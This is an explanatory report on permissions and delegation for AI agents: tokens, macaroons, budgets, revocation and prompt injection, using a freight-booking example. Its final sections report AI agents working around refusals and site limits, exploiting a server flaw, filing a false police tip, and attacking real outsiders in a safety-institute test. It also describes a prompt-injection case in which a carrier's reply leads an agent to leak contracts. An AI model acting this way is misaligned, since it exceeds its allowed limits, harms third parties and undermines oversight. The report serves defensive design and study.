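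Experiments on ordinary access policies support the objection. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) asked a model to turn 372 written rules into code. With a single prompt, 15.3% of the results passed every check, compared with 50.3% when software split each rule into parts and tested the code. Some failures were only matters of style, but others were dangerous. The model turned "the assigned nurse" into any nurse and left out conditions such as "for their team". *Reparo* (2026) reports that after automatic repairs, 99% to 100% of model-written policies were valid in form. But the more conditions a decision combined, the less often the policies agreed with independently generated test answers. Alder's order combines three conditions, covering the shipment, the price and the date.

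Sharma and colleagues reply that PAuth's errors are almost always safe. PAuth refuses anything its rules don't allow, so a wrong rule would help an attacker only if it happened to match the attacker's account number or amount. This argument is convincing for a garbled value but not for a missing condition. If the model leaves out "under €2,000", PAuth will accept the shipment at whatever price Birch quotes.

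A person can catch some of these errors. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes turning written instructions into structured permissions that people can review. An employee who sees "shipment 4471, any price, by Friday" will probably notice the problem, but is less likely to notice it in the fortieth request of the day.

### A role as the ceiling

Roles are useful here because they don't depend on the task. Let *C* be the set of actions that the role allows and *G* the set that the task grant allows. If Birch requires both to allow an action, the agent can do only what is in *C* ∩ *G*. If the model derives the wrong grant, the agent still can't do anything outside *C*.

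Suppose the role lets Alder's agent book Alder's shipments for up to €5,000 each. If the model drops the price condition from the grant, the agent might pay €4,900 instead of €2,000, but not €50,000. If the model also drops the shipment, the agent might book the wrong load for Alder, but it can't book another customer's.

Several designs combine limits in this way. Zhou and Zhang define a task grant as bounded by the organisation's policy. Ibrahim and Li leave a company's existing rules unchanged and add separate limits for agents, and an action must satisfy both. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives a general formula for combining two limits. The combined limit allows only the resources, actions and types of data that both allow, and forbids any combination of actions that either forbids.

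Implementation details can undo this. Progent supports fixed rules that apply to every task, and its software checks them before the task's own rules. A call that the fixed rules forbid is blocked, but a call that they explicitly allow goes ahead even if the task's own rules would have blocked it. An administrator who wrote "allow bookings up to €5,000" would therefore cancel the €2,000 limit. In Progent, administrators have to write a ceiling as a prohibition, such as "forbid bookings above €5,000".

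A task grant is still necessary when there is a ceiling. Sharma and colleagues point out that a $500 limit doesn't allow an agent to pay $499 when its user said $100. A limit on each booking also doesn't restrict the total, so an agent could make 100 bookings at €4,900 each unless Birch keeps a running total. Surapani and colleagues list such combined limits among the main unsolved problems.

Alder can avoid most of the derivation problem for routine orders because its purchasing system already stores the shipment number, price limit and delivery date, which ordinary software can copy into a Rich Authorization Request. Only tasks that arrive as free text need a model to interpret them. Birch can then keep its ceilings coarse. Six roles would be enough, one for each function, with a rule that checks the company and the price against Birch's own records.

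## How do permissions stay bounded when agents delegate to other agents?

A manager at Alder approves shipment 4471 to Oslo for at most €2,000. Alder's purchasing agent books it with Birch's agent, which hires Cedar's agent to prepare the customs declaration. Cedar's agent needs the invoice for the goods, which is in Alder's document service. Whether the service should show the invoice to an agent the manager has never heard of depends on what each agent passed to the next.

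### Using the manager's name

Forwarding the manager's own token from agent to agent would be impersonation, with the drawbacks described earlier. Cedar's agent could use every permission the token carries, and the document service's log would show only the manager's name.

*RFC 8693*, the OAuth standard for exchanging one token for another, also allows a server to issue a narrower token in the manager's name. The token could cover only this invoice and expire in a minute. This would limit the damage a thief could do, but the wrong party would still appear in the log.

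### Token exchange and the actor claim

Cedar's agent can instead get a token that names both itself and the manager, in four steps:

1. Birch's agent sends Cedar's agent the job, along with a token that identifies the manager as the person the work is for.
2. Cedar's agent sends this token to Alder's authorisation server as the *subject token*. It adds an *actor token* that proves its own identity, and asks for permission to read the invoice.
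3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether Cedar's agent may act for the manager. The subject token can help by listing who may do so, in a field called may_act.
4. The server issues a new token for the document service.

The new token has an actor claim, a field called act that identifies the party now acting. Earlier actors can appear inside it, one within another:

```
subject: Alder's manager
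  actor: Cedar's agent
    earlier actor: Birch's agent
      earlier actor: Alder's purchasing agent
```

Alder can now see from its log how the request reached Cedar. But the standard requires the document service to base its decision only on the token's main contents and the current actor, not on earlier actors. If Alder has barred Birch from handling its invoices, the service can't use Birch's presence in the list as a reason to refuse Cedar.

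The server's policy also determines what the new token permits, so the exchange alone doesn't guarantee that permissions shrink at each step. Alder's server first has to recognise Cedar's agent, which requires one of the federation arrangements described earlier.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six ways to make the list of actors reliable enough to base decisions on. In three of them, the authorisation server vouches for the list. In the other three, each actor also signs its own step, so a later party doesn't have to rely on the server alone. Each group has one option that shows the next party the whole list, one that shows a selection and one that shows at most the current actor. Birch might prefer one of the shorter lists if it doesn't want its subcontractors to know who its customers are.

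That draft expired on 2 November 2026. McGuinness (2026) objects in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards also lack a consistent way to represent actors across token types. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several delegations.

### Three linked tokens

With token exchange, the document service has to take the authorisation server's word that the manager delegated anything. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* instead has the user sign the delegation. The design uses three tokens:

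- **The user's ID token** comes from the identity provider and identifies Alder's manager, as in an ordinary login.
- **The agent's ID token** identifies the purchasing agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- **The delegation token**, which the manager signs, authorises the agent. It contains the limits on the task, an expiry time or an address for checking revocation, and a reference to each of the other two tokens, such as a hash.

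Birch checks all three signatures and confirms that the references match. If a thief copies the delegation token and presents it with another agent's ID token, the hash won't match and Birch can refuse.

The agent's ID token could also prevent some honest mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a medical portal gives a text-only agent a patient's full records, including a video, and a doctor relies on the agent's incomplete diagnosis. If the token had shown that the agent couldn't process video, the portal could have asked a person to check. Similarly, Cedar might learn from the token that an agent can't read scanned invoices.

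These tokens work well for the step from the manager to the purchasing agent. They are less convenient for the steps to Birch and Cedar, because the manager can't be expected to sign a new token whenever one company's agent hires another's. The agents need a way to pass on part of a permission themselves.

### Macaroons

A macaroon is a token that any holder can restrict further without contacting the service that issued it. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) built the design in *Macaroons* from HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short value. Without the key, nobody can practically compute the right value for a new message, and the value doesn't reveal the key.

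Alder's document service keeps a secret key *K*. To issue a macaroon, it picks a random identifier *id* and computes a signature:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*)

Each further restriction produces a new signature, with the previous signature as the key:

*s*ᵢ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ₋₁, restriction *i*)

Suppose Alder's purchasing agent holds a macaroon with the signature *s*₀. Before it hires Birch, it adds the restriction "shipment = 4471" and computes *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "shipment = 4471"). It sends Birch the macaroon's identifier, the restriction and *s*₁, but not *s*₀. Birch's agent then adds "document = invoice", computes *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "document = invoice") and sends Cedar the identifier, both restrictions and *s*₂.

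Cedar's agent can add a third restriction, such as "before Friday", because it has *s*₂, which is all it needs to compute *s*₃. To remove "document = invoice", it would need *s*₁, which it never received and can't work out from *s*₂. If it edits the text of a restriction, the signature no longer matches. The document service detects this by recomputing every step from *K* and comparing the result with the signature it received. It then checks the request against every restriction and refuses if any fails. Adding "document = any" would not widen access, because "document = invoice" still applies.

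The mathematics protects Alder from Cedar, but not from careless delegation by Birch. Birch's agent still holds *s*₁ and could send it to Cedar by mistake. Cedar could then read every document about the shipment, but nothing about other shipments. Zhou and Zhang describe a design, CAPMAS, in which a language model selects the scope and macaroons prevent later agents from widening it. As with Progent, the model can choose too wide a scope at the start.

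A restriction can also require proof from another service. Alder's agent could require the holder to show a fresh confirmation from a login service. The login service issues this confirmation as a second macaroon, and the document service checks the two together. A stolen macaroon is then useless to a thief who can't log in. The hosting company Fly.io uses this method, and its engineers write in *Macaroons Escalated Quickly* that customers' permission tokens are almost safe to email.

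Macaroons have one serious drawback for work between companies. Checking one requires *K*, and anyone with *K* can also create macaroons. Cedar's agent doesn't have *K*, so it can't tell whether the macaroon it got from Birch is genuine until it tries to use it. The need to restrict *K* can also arise inside one company. Fly.io didn't want all of its thousands of servers to be able to create tokens, so it checks signatures in an isolated service and lets other servers store the results. Its engineers say people talk about macaroons far more than they use them.

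### AIP carries signed chains between companies

The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures, so any company can check a token without being able to forge one. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, builds the longer type of token from Biscuit, an existing format to which holders can add signed blocks. For the booking, the token would grow as follows:

1. Alder's system signs the first block. It lets the purchasing agent read documents about shipment 4471, and it sets an expiry time, a spending ceiling and the maximum number of further delegations, which is three by default.
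2. The purchasing agent adds a block that names Birch's agent, narrows the permissions and gives a reason for the delegation.
3. Birch's agent adds a similar block for Cedar's agent, limited to the invoice.
4. Cedar's agent presents the token. The document service gets the signers' public keys, checks every signature and rejects the token if any block allows more than the one before it.

Cedar's agent may then add a final block that records the result and the cost. By default nobody else confirms this record.

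With two delegations, as here, the token was about 1.2 to 1.3 kilobytes, and checking it took 0.25 to 0.40 milliseconds, depending on the programming language. Each extra delegation added 340 to 380 bytes. Prakash also timed two agents that used the model Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete a task. AIP accounted for 2.35 milliseconds of the total 2.75 seconds, or less than 0.1%. The cryptography itself therefore took little time, but all the programs ran on one machine, so the results leave out network delays, such as the time Alder would need to fetch Birch's public key.

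AIP rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's security test, while ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six types of attack. The tokens missed attacks that exceeded the delegation limit or left out the reason for a delegation. Ordinary tokens have no rules about either, so they were bound to fail those tests. The result confirms that AIP enforces its own rules, but it is weak evidence that AIP is safer against other attacks.

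Prakash's comparison with OAuth is also partly wrong. The paper states that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain, but nested actor claims can provide one. The better argument for AIP is that Birch's agent can narrow a token by itself, while token exchange requires a call to an authorisation server each time.

### Three agents with €2,000 each

Attenuation limits each permission only by the one it came from, so it doesn't limit what several agents spend together. Suppose the purchasing agent splits the search for a carrier among three sub-agents and gives each a token with a €2,000 limit. No token exceeds the manager's limit, but if each sub-agent makes a €2,000 booking, Alder spends €6,000. With *n* sub-agents, the total could reach *n* × €2,000.

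AIP has this gap by design. Its spending ceilings apply to each token separately, and the service that checks a token doesn't add up spending across tokens. Prakash leaves tracking the total to the software that runs the agents.

One remedy is for the parent agent to divide its budget among its children. In *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, a parent loses whatever allowance it gives to a child. If the purchasing agent splits its €2,000 into €700, €700 and €600 for its three sub-agents, it has nothing left, and they can't spend more than €2,000 between them. An early version mistakenly accepted negative amounts, so an agent with €2,000 could give a child −€500 and end up with €2,500.

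Dividing the money can also block sensible purchases. If the best carrier charges €900, none of the three sub-agents can book it, even though Alder still has the full €2,000.

The alternative is a shared counter. *Agent libOS* (2026) counts each use of a resource against the limits of the agent and every agent above it. *FactGate* (2026) applies the same idea to data. All agents descended from the same task share one record of the facts they have seen, and a fact counts only once even if several of them request it.

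A shared counter has to check and deduct in one uninterrupted step. Otherwise two sub-agents can both read "€2,000 left" and both book for €1,500. Khan (2026) tested this in *Token Budgets* with agents paying for calls to AI models. The agents overspent in all 30 runs without a lock on the counter, and in none with one. Khan also collected 63 cases of overspending on model calls from public reports about 21 software projects, which shows that such failures happen in practice but not how common they are.

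Lost messages cause a harder problem. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe a sequence that would look like this at Alder:

1. Sub-agents A and B get €1,000 each. B spends its €1,000.
2. A orders a truck for €1,000, but the reply gets lost.
3. Alder's software assumes that the order failed and gives A's €1,000 to B.
4. B spends that too.
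5. A's order turns out to have gone through, and Alder has spent €3,000.

Zhu and Wang's remedy is never to release money just because time has passed. A's €1,000 stays set aside until the carrier confirms that the order succeeded or failed. At any moment, every euro belongs to exactly one category:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + spent + forfeited = issued

"In transit" means on its way from one agent to another. "Quarantined" money belongs to an order with an unknown outcome. If nobody can ever establish the outcome, Alder forfeits that part of the budget, so no agent may use it again.

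They also prove that no design can let agents spend from the same money while out of contact and still guarantee that they stay within the limit. Suppose A and B lose contact with each other and with the counter. If each is still allowed to spend the same last €1,000, both might spend it, because neither can see what the other has done. Alder must either assign the money to one of them in advance or make both wait. A freight booking can usually wait, so a shared counter suits Alder better than a fixed division.

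Alder has to run that counter itself, because Birch can't see what Alder's agents spend with other carriers. If Birch issued the token as a macaroon, Alder could add a restriction that requires fresh confirmation from Alder's budget service. Birch would then accept each sub-agent's order only after that service had set the money aside.

### Taking a permission back

The simplest way to revoke a token is to let it expire. AIP's first version relies mainly on this, with lifetimes of under an hour, and has no working system for revoking tokens sooner. Suppose Alder withdraws its permission and the news takes *d* minutes to arrive. If the agent makes *v* requests a minute and its token lasts *L* minutes, it may make up to *v*(*L* + *d*) requests after the withdrawal. At two bookings a minute, with a five-minute token and a one-minute delay, that is up to 12 unwanted bookings.

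The service can instead look up a token's status each time it receives the token. Ibrahim and Li store the delegations as live relations, which the service evaluates at every request, so deleting "Birch delegates to Cedar" takes effect at the next check. But the service needs access to up-to-date records, and Alder, Birch and Cedar would have to agree on who keeps them.

How far a revocation reaches depends on the type of token. When Fly.io revokes a macaroon by its identifier, every macaroon derived from it stops working too. That is useful after a theft, but Alder couldn't use it to cut off Cedar without also cutting off Birch. Token exchange doesn't tie the new token closely to the old one, so Cedar's token may keep working after Alder has revoked Birch's, unless the server's developers have linked the two.

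Neither method deals well with an agent that has permission from two sources. Suppose Cedar's agent may read the invoice because Birch's agent delegated the job to it, and Alder's own export agent also did so directly. Cedar's agent has in turn given a translation agent access. If Birch withdraws its delegation, Cedar's agent should keep its access because the export agent's delegation still stands.

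Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat the delegations as a graph *G* with an arrow from each agent to those it delegates to. Let reach(*G*) be the set of agents that somebody can get to by following arrows from a trusted starting point, such as Alder. When a delegation *e* ends, the agents that should lose permission are:

reach(*G*) ∖ reach(*G* without *e*)

The symbol ∖ means "except those in". When *e* is Birch's delegation to Cedar, the set is empty, because the path through the export agent remains. If Birch had been the only source, the set would contain both Cedar's agent and the translation agent.

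Simpler rules revoke too much or too little. Revoking everything below the withdrawn delegation would needlessly cut off Cedar and the translator, while following the delegations only within one company would miss agents elsewhere that should lose access.

Liu and colleagues compared these rules on 500 recorded runs of agent workflows they had built. In the 320 withdrawals where the affected agent still had another source of permission, VERA always preserved its access, and the rule that revokes everything below never did. The company-only rule missed some agents in each of the 880 withdrawals that should have reached agents in another organisation. These numbers confirm the logic but don't measure how often real agents have two sources of permission.

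When agents withdraw several delegations at once, the software has to remove all their arrows before it works out which agents are still reachable. Suppose Birch and the export agent both end their delegations to Cedar. If the software checks each withdrawal separately, it finds that Cedar still has the other source, so no agent loses access. In tests on random graphs, separate checks missed at least one agent that should have lost access in about 21% of cases.

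VERA applies only where permission from any one source is enough, so it doesn't cover cases where two parties must both approve. It would also be the wrong rule if Alder discovered that an attacker controlled Cedar's agent, because Alder would then want to cancel that agent's access from every source. VERA determines who should lose permission but doesn't send the notices, and a company that hasn't received one will keep accepting the agent.

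### Can Alder know in advance where a permission may end up?

Before delegating anything, Alder might want to know whether a stranger could ever get access to its invoices. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no method can answer this kind of question for every system.

Their model is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might access. Each cell lists rights, such as "read". Commands change the table under stated conditions. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give another program the right to read it. Commands can also add and delete rows and columns. The safety question is whether some sequence of commands could put a given right in a cell that didn't have it before.

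The proof shows that such a table can imitate any computer program. Each position in the program's memory has its own row and column, and more can be added when the program needs more memory. A right in the cell where they meet records the symbol stored at that position, and the commands copy the program's steps. A special right appears only if the program stops. A method that could always answer the safety question could therefore determine whether any given program will stop, which Alan Turing had proved impossible in 1936.

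Alder's own system may still be predictable, because the proof only rules out a method that works for every possible set of commands. The proof also relies on both complex commands and an unlimited supply of new rows. If nobody can create new users or objects, only finitely many tables are possible, and software can in principle check them all. The question can also be answered if each command makes only one change. Agents that create sub-agents add new rows, so the first exception often won't apply to them.

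Designers can instead restrict how rights spread. In the take–grant model, a program can copy rights only from programs it has a "take" right over, and pass on its own rights only to programs it has a "grant" right over. Lipton and Snyder showed in 1977 that the time to answer the safety question then grows only in proportion to the size of the system.

Li, Mitchell and Winsborough showed in 2005 that software can also efficiently answer most such questions about RT, the language in which Birch can define its bookers through its partners' roles. Adding a statement in RT can give someone a role but never take one away, so the software finds the worst case by assuming that every party Birch doesn't control has made every statement it could, then checking who is a booker.

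Under Birch's rule that any partner's purchaser is a booker, anyone could become a booker, because Alder can call anyone a purchaser. If Birch also requires a test by the freight association, and trusts the association not to add unsuitable agents, only agents the association has tested could become bookers. Software can also answer harder questions, such as whether every member of one role will always belong to another, but it may take impractically long for large sets of rules.

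Attenuated tokens give Alder a simpler guarantee about what others can do. However many agents receive a token derived from "read the documents for shipment 4471", none can use it to read about another shipment. The guarantee doesn't cover who receives the token. AIP limits the number of steps in a chain, but an agent can delegate to many others at each step, and a macaroon without a login condition works for anyone who has a copy. Alder can add a restriction that names the permitted companies. Even then, once Cedar's agent has read the invoice, it can send the text to anyone without passing on a token.

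## What changes when the permission holder chooses its own actions?

Tokens and roles limit what Alder's agent may do, but the agent still chooses among the permitted actions. An ordinary booking program instead follows steps that a programmer has already written. Designers of access controls for ordinary programs could therefore rely on five assumptions that agents weaken.

| Assumption | Ordinary booking program | Alder's purchasing agent |
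|---|---|---|
| The owner knows at the time of the grant which permissions the job needs | The code contains every call | The agent settles its plan while it works |
| Data doesn't give orders | The program stores a carrier's remarks as text | The agent may act on them |
| Permissions that are safe separately are safe together | The program combines them only as its programmer intended | The agent can combine them in any order |
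| The set of resources is fixed | The program uses accounts that somebody set up for it | The agent may open accounts or rent computers |
| A refusal ends the matter | The program reports an error and stops | The agent may look for another way |

These assumptions were never entirely true. Attackers have long hidden database commands in web forms, for example. But a programmer could find and fix that flaw in the code, whereas nobody can list in advance everything an agent might decide to do.

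### The agent settles its plan after the grant

Suppose a manager asks Alder's agent for the most reliable cheap carrier to Oslo. The agent could compare carriers' past deliveries inside Alder's systems, or upload two years of shipping records to an outside analytics service. Either plan might work, but uploading the records would reveal to another company who Alder's customers are and how much they buy.

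MiniScope fits permissions to whichever plan the agent submits, so if the agent chose to upload the records, permission to upload would count as necessary. Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that least privilege, the principle of granting only what a task needs, has to start with the choice of plan. Let *G* be the permissions the agent already has and *A*(*π*) the permissions that a plan *π* needs. Among the plans that would do the job well enough, the agent should first look for one with

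*A*(*π*) ⊆ *G*

If it finds none, it can ask for a specific extra permission or offer the manager a more modest result.

The agent may need some access just to find out which plans are possible. Zhou and Zhang suggest granting permission in stages. Alder's agent could start with permission to look at carriers' rates and a summary of past deliveries, and use what it learns to find a plan that its existing permissions allow. Any further permission would need separate approval.

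Zhou and Zhang's survey doesn't test this proposal. MiniScope's tests start from a given plan, so they can't show whether the agent overlooked a less intrusive one. The agent also needs time to work out several plans, and it isn't always clear which is less intrusive. For example, one plan may need access to sensitive files inside Alder, while another sends less sensitive data outside it.

### Permissions that depend on current evidence

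A permission can suit the plan and still stop being justified before the agent uses it. Alder might replace the model behind its agent, or a port strike might triple freight prices while the agent stays the same. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes that an agent's permissions should depend on current evidence of its reliability. At Alder, this could work as follows:

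1. A manager sets a ceiling, such as bookings of up to €5,000 without approval.
2. Alder records the evidence that justifies this, such as a trial of 500 bookings, along with the model, routes and prices in the trial.
3. Software monitors those conditions. Evidence counts only if it is still valid and applies to the present situation.
4. When prices leave the tested range, the trial no longer applies. Alder's rules then cut the limit to €500 or require approval for each booking.
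5. A new trial can restore the limit, but never above the manager's ceiling.

Each change in the agent's permissions gets a new version number, so that actions waiting in a queue can't go ahead on an outdated approval. In Shajari's example, a trading agent's order receives approval under version 41. Before the order goes out, new evidence leads to a lower trading limit for the agent, and the version becomes 42. Software at the last step rejects the order because its approval is out of date, and the agent has to apply again.

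Shajari tested the design with scripted trading scenarios and a simulated broker. The tests covered rejecting outdated orders and reducing and restoring the agent's permissions. They show that the software can follow its rules in one field, which is all Shajari claims.

The main drawback is that somebody has to write down what each permission depends on. If Alder forgets to list "no port strike" as a condition, the old trial will still count during a strike. The version check also has to happen where the action takes effect. For a freight booking, that is at Birch, which has to ask Alder whether version 41 is current.

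### Text that gives orders

Norm Hardy described the original confused deputy in 1988. Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, had a compiler that turned customers' source code into a form the computer could run. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

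The compiler wrote statistics for Tymshare and debugging output for the customer, but its requests to the operating system didn't show which of the two each request was for. Hardy proposed combining a file's name and the permission to use it in one object, called a capability. The customer would then have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and would not have had one for the billing file.

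Prompt injection can cause similar confusion without any mistake in the code. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one sequence of text, and it has no fully reliable way to separate them. Suppose Alder's agent asks for a quote, and Birch replies that customers must first forward their contracts with other carriers to qualify for the €1,400 rate. Alder's agent has permission to read those contracts and write to suppliers, so it can comply. If it does, Birch gets the contracts without logging in to Alder's systems, and Alder's log shows its own agent using a valid token to send a file it had permission to open.

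Birch may not know about the sentence, because somebody else could have planted it in a document that Birch's agent copied into the reply. Capabilities alone wouldn't prevent the leak, since Alder's agent properly holds the permission for each step and the attacker only has to influence how the agent uses those permissions.

Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way around authorisation, in which an agent uses the user's authority to follow instructions in text from an outside service. They argue that a check before each action needs to cover both who delegated the permission and where the text that prompted the action came from. The manager's request authorises the agent to book with Birch, but Birch's reply doesn't authorise it to send contracts.

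The agent still has to use what Birch tells it. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between supplying evidence and having the authority to change what the agent may do. Birch's reply can establish that the price is €1,400, but it can't add a recipient for Alder's contracts. Limiting the form of the reply isn't enough to enforce this distinction. If the agent asks whether a surcharge has approval and accepts only "yes" or "no", a "yes" from Birch could still release the money, so Alder has to decide beforehand whose approval counts.

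CaMeL, one of the defences in the earlier comparison, implements this separation in software. One model receives only the manager's request and writes a short program, such as "get three quotes, choose the cheapest and book it if it costs less than €2,000". A second model, which has no tools, reads the carriers' replies and extracts the prices. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where every value came from and checks a policy before each tool call. A sentence in Birch's reply might cause the second model to extract a wrong price, but it can't add a step to the program.

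In that comparison, CaMeL stopped most planted attacks but also blocked many calls that the tasks needed. Part of the difficulty is that a program written in advance can't easily respond to new information. If Birch replies that the Friday ferry has been cancelled, a useful agent would look for another route, but the program may have no step for that.

Limits outside the model can reduce the damage when other defences fail. InfoQ (2026) describes an exercise in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, sent out confidential data in 24 of 25 attempts. The exercise showed that restrictions on files and outgoing connections have to block credential theft even when a request appears authorised. InfoQ also reports that Anthropic's Claude Cowork product exposed a limitation of lists of approved web domains. Approving a domain doesn't identify who will receive a file, because the domain may offer accounts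 to anyone, as a file-sharing site does.

### Two safe permissions and one leak

Alder's agent can read the quotes that carriers send in, and it can send messages to carriers. Together, these permissions let it leak quotes, because it needs the first to see a quote and the second to pass it on.

Suppose another carrier has quoted Alder €1,400 and Birch is about to offer €1,150. Birch's agent asks what price it has to beat. Alder's agent, trying to get a good deal, says €1,400. Birch then offers €1,390, so Alder pays €240 more than it needed to and has disclosed the other carrier's confidential quote. This doesn't require prompt injection, because Birch's question is a normal part of bargaining.

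An administrator who reviews permissions one at a time won't find harmful combinations. With *n* permissions there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 30 permissions make 435 pairs. They also make 4,060 groups of three. Most of these combinations are harmless, but somebody would have to work out which are not.

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a rule that lets an agent read sensitive data or publish to outsiders, but not both. Each permission is acceptable alone, so software can enforce the rule only by checking everything the agent holds. Dynamic separation of duty enforces such rules for roles within one session. But an agent could save the €1,400 figure in its memory on Monday and mention it to Birch in a new session on Tuesday, or pass it to a sub-agent that is allowed to send messages.

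One remedy is to keep a longer history. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that record earlier actions or disclosures and reject forbidden combinations, including one that keeps its record across tasks. These systems depend on someone writing the right prohibitions.

Other systems label the data. Software would mark the carrier's quote "Alder only", copy that label to anything derived from the quote, and block any message to Birch that carries the label. But once a model has read the quote, software usually can't determine which words in the model's next message depend on it. To be safe, a system would label everything the model writes afterwards, including the booking.

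Alder could avoid this by splitting the job between two agents. One would read all the quotes and return only the name of the best carrier. The other would make the booking without seeing the quotes. But the booking agent then couldn't use a competing offer to bargain, even when that would have saved money.

Limits can also be lost when permissions pass from one system to another. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the token for the mail service contains only the permission "send mail". The mail service would therefore deliver the summary to Bob as well, even though it checks the token correctly. Zhou and Zhang propose giving each tool a description of the data it can send and to whom, which software could compare with the policy. If a supplier changes the tool so that it forwards data to another company,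 the description will be wrong until somebody updates it.

The evidence for these remedies is mostly theoretical. The survey cites computer-checked proofs for LLMbda, a formal model of agents. These proofs establish limits on how protected data can affect what outsiders see, but only for systems that match the model.

### Resources the agent acquires while working

To finish a booking, Alder's agent might open an account on a customs website or rent a computer to convert a large file. Each new resource can give it powers that nobody considered when granting its permissions.

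Zhu and Wang imagine a task that allows an agent to spend $20 on one isolated computer with read-only access. The agent orders it, the price is within the limit, the payment clears and the receipt matches the order, so every check on the purchase succeeds. But the provider delivers an administrator's credential that can also reach outside networks. They prove that no check of the transaction alone can be right every time, because a harmless delivery and a dangerous one can have identical records.

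A spending limit alone can't stop an agent from acquiring more resources than it's allowed, since some are free. An agent allowed only one helper could sign up for four free ones under different names. It could also get a refund for a service and keep a credential that still works.

Their design puts a program called a broker between the agent and the provider:

1. The broker checks the proposed purchase and reserves the money.
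2. It places the order and keeps whatever the provider returns in quarantine, where the agent can't use it.
3. Software checks with the provider what the resource can really do, such as which networks it can reach and whether it can create more accounts. If an essential fact is missing, the software assumes a known worst case or leaves the resource in quarantine.
4. The broker compares these powers with the task's limits, counting everything the agent and its helpers already hold. It can apply a "read or publish, but not both" rule here.
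5. If the resource passes, the agent receives a reference to it but not the password or key. Every later use goes through the broker, which checks again.

The reference version of the design accepted all 20 harmless test sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In another test, the broker controlled Docker, software that runs programs in separate containers. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorised request to start a container. Zhu and Wang chose the cases and wrote the rules, so the tests confirm that the software enforces its rules, but don't show how it would handle an unfamiliar provider.

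Each provider needs its own software to translate its settings into the broker's terms. Zhu and Wang examined 32 units of information from five sources, and none supplied everything the broker would need. The broker also works only if the agent can't bypass it. The set-up Zhu and Wang tested therefore excludes agents with a general command line or direct access to the network, although many useful agents have both.

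An agent can also use a resource without acquiring it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in September 2026 OpenAI confirmed an incident in which its agents turned a little-known German wiki into a message board during a research task. Investigators found about 18,000 posts. If a site lets anyone post, there may be no new account or credential for a broker to quarantine, so somebody would have to control what the agents send.

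### When an agent works around a refusal

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported a series of unintended actions by Claude on real websites. It classed most of them as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*).

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several cases. When a university's public calculation tool returned an error, a model exploited a flaw in the university's server to finish the job. Another model lost access to a practice copy of a government form and submitted the real one. In two cases a model got data from public bodies without paying the usual fee. Several models also got around a limit Anthropic had put on its own web tools to block unwanted actions.

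In the best-known case, which had a different cause, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder while inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in or sharing personal information but did not forbid submitting forms. The police site marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic discovered it more than two months later, a delay that the police called "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Anthropic judged that all these cases had minimal real-world effects.

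A July 2026 test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, had a more serious outcome. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security challenge on a simulated network, using seven models. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to support it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

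The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks, and it hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also attacked outsiders in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

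Clearer information doesn't seem to have been enough to stop Mythos 5. In October, AISI replayed the situation and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the rate of attacks didn't fall, even though the model agreed that an attack would be harmful. The choice of model made a large difference. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that in Anthropic's own replays from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

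Besides changing its training, Anthropic added checks outside the model. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that monitors tests in real time. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task matters because an agent whose action is only blocked can try something else.

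After the October cases, Anthropic added automatic detection of similar behaviour. iXBT's *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026) reports that the new controls blocked every described case in Anthropic's tests. The controls needed to pass this test, but it was not demanding because the developers already knew what to look for.

Anthropic's security work delayed its other work. The company paused some training and moved staff to security, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

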